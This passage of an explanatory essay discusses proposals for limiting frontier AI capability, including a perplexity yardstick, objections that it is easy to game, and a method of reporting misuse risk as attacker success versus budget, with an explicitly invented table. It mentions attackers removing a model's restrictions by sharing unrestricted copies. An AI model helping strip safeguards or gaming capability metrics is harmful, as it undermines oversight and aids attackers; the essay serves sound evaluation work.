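In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit that wouldn't depend on choosing a version to attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. As a yardstick, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It comes from the quantity L that pretraining lowers:

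perplexity = e^L

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is appealing here because the tester only has to feed in text and read off the probabilities, without a clever prompt, a tool or a scaffold. This makes a raw model as easy to measure as any other, and a mistake like the Japanese institute's 0.61 much less likely.

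Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction.

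The GLM models support Kaplan's point. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so perplexity measured on that base is identical for both, although one is far better at hacking. Measuring the finished models might be even more misleading, because post-training moves a model away from predicting ordinary text, so the more dangerous version could get the worse score. Perplexity may be useful for limiting the size of pretraining runs, but it can't replace tests of what a finished model can do.

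### Stating danger as a function of budget

Any single score hides an assumption about the attacker. A clearer way to report results would be to give the best performance that attackers can reach at several levels of spending:

D(B) = the highest success rate on a set of dangerous tasks that anyone can reach with this release by spending at most B

The budget B covers everything an attacker has to pay for, including preparation, computing, hired skill and failed attempts. Testers would try several methods at each budget and keep the best result, so D can't fall as B rises. UK AISI already publishes part of such a curve by plotting the number of steps a model completes against the tokens it uses. It estimates that a full 100-million-token run costs about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its plots don't include money spent on improving the model before the run.

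All the success rates below are invented. The last column assumes that people have already shared an unrestricted copy of the older model.

| Attacker's budget | New model, raw weights only | New model, chat weights on release day | New model, after someone shares an unrestricted copy | Best older open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1% | 4% | 12% | 6% |
| $10,000 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 14% |
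| $1,000,000 | 30% | 34% | 34% | 26% |

Comparing the table's columns shows how much difficulty of use adds to an attacker's costs. An attacker with only the raw weights needs $10,000 to do what a shared, unrestricted copy allows for $100. At a budget of $1 million, the difference almost disappears because the attacker can pay for nearly all the missing training. If someone tuned the raw weights and posted the result, the figures in the raw column would also move closer to those in the other columns.

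Marginal risk depends on the attacker's budget and the date. On release day, an attacker with $100 would do better with the older model, so the new one adds nothing for that person. After someone shares an unrestricted copy of the new model, the same attacker would succeed twice as often with it as with the older one. A worst-case test at $1 million would show success rates of 34% for the new model and 26% for the older one on both dates, so it would miss this change.

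Suppose that 1,000 people with $100, 50 with $10,000 and two with $1 million each attempt one attack, using whichever model serves them best. With only the older model, about 68 succeed. The new chat model raises that to 71 on release day and to 132 after the unrestricted copy appears. Nearly all the increase comes from people with $100. But if each success by the richest two did 1,000 times as much harm as anyone else's, the small increase in their success would add more harm than all the other increases combined, and the worst-case test would matter most.

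Nobody has good figures for how many attackers belong in each row, so testers should publish the rate for each row separately and let others estimate the number of attackers. They should also say how many attempts they allowed, since a login page permits far fewer than a copied program. They should date every curve, because a new scaffold can raise the whole curve without any change to the weights.
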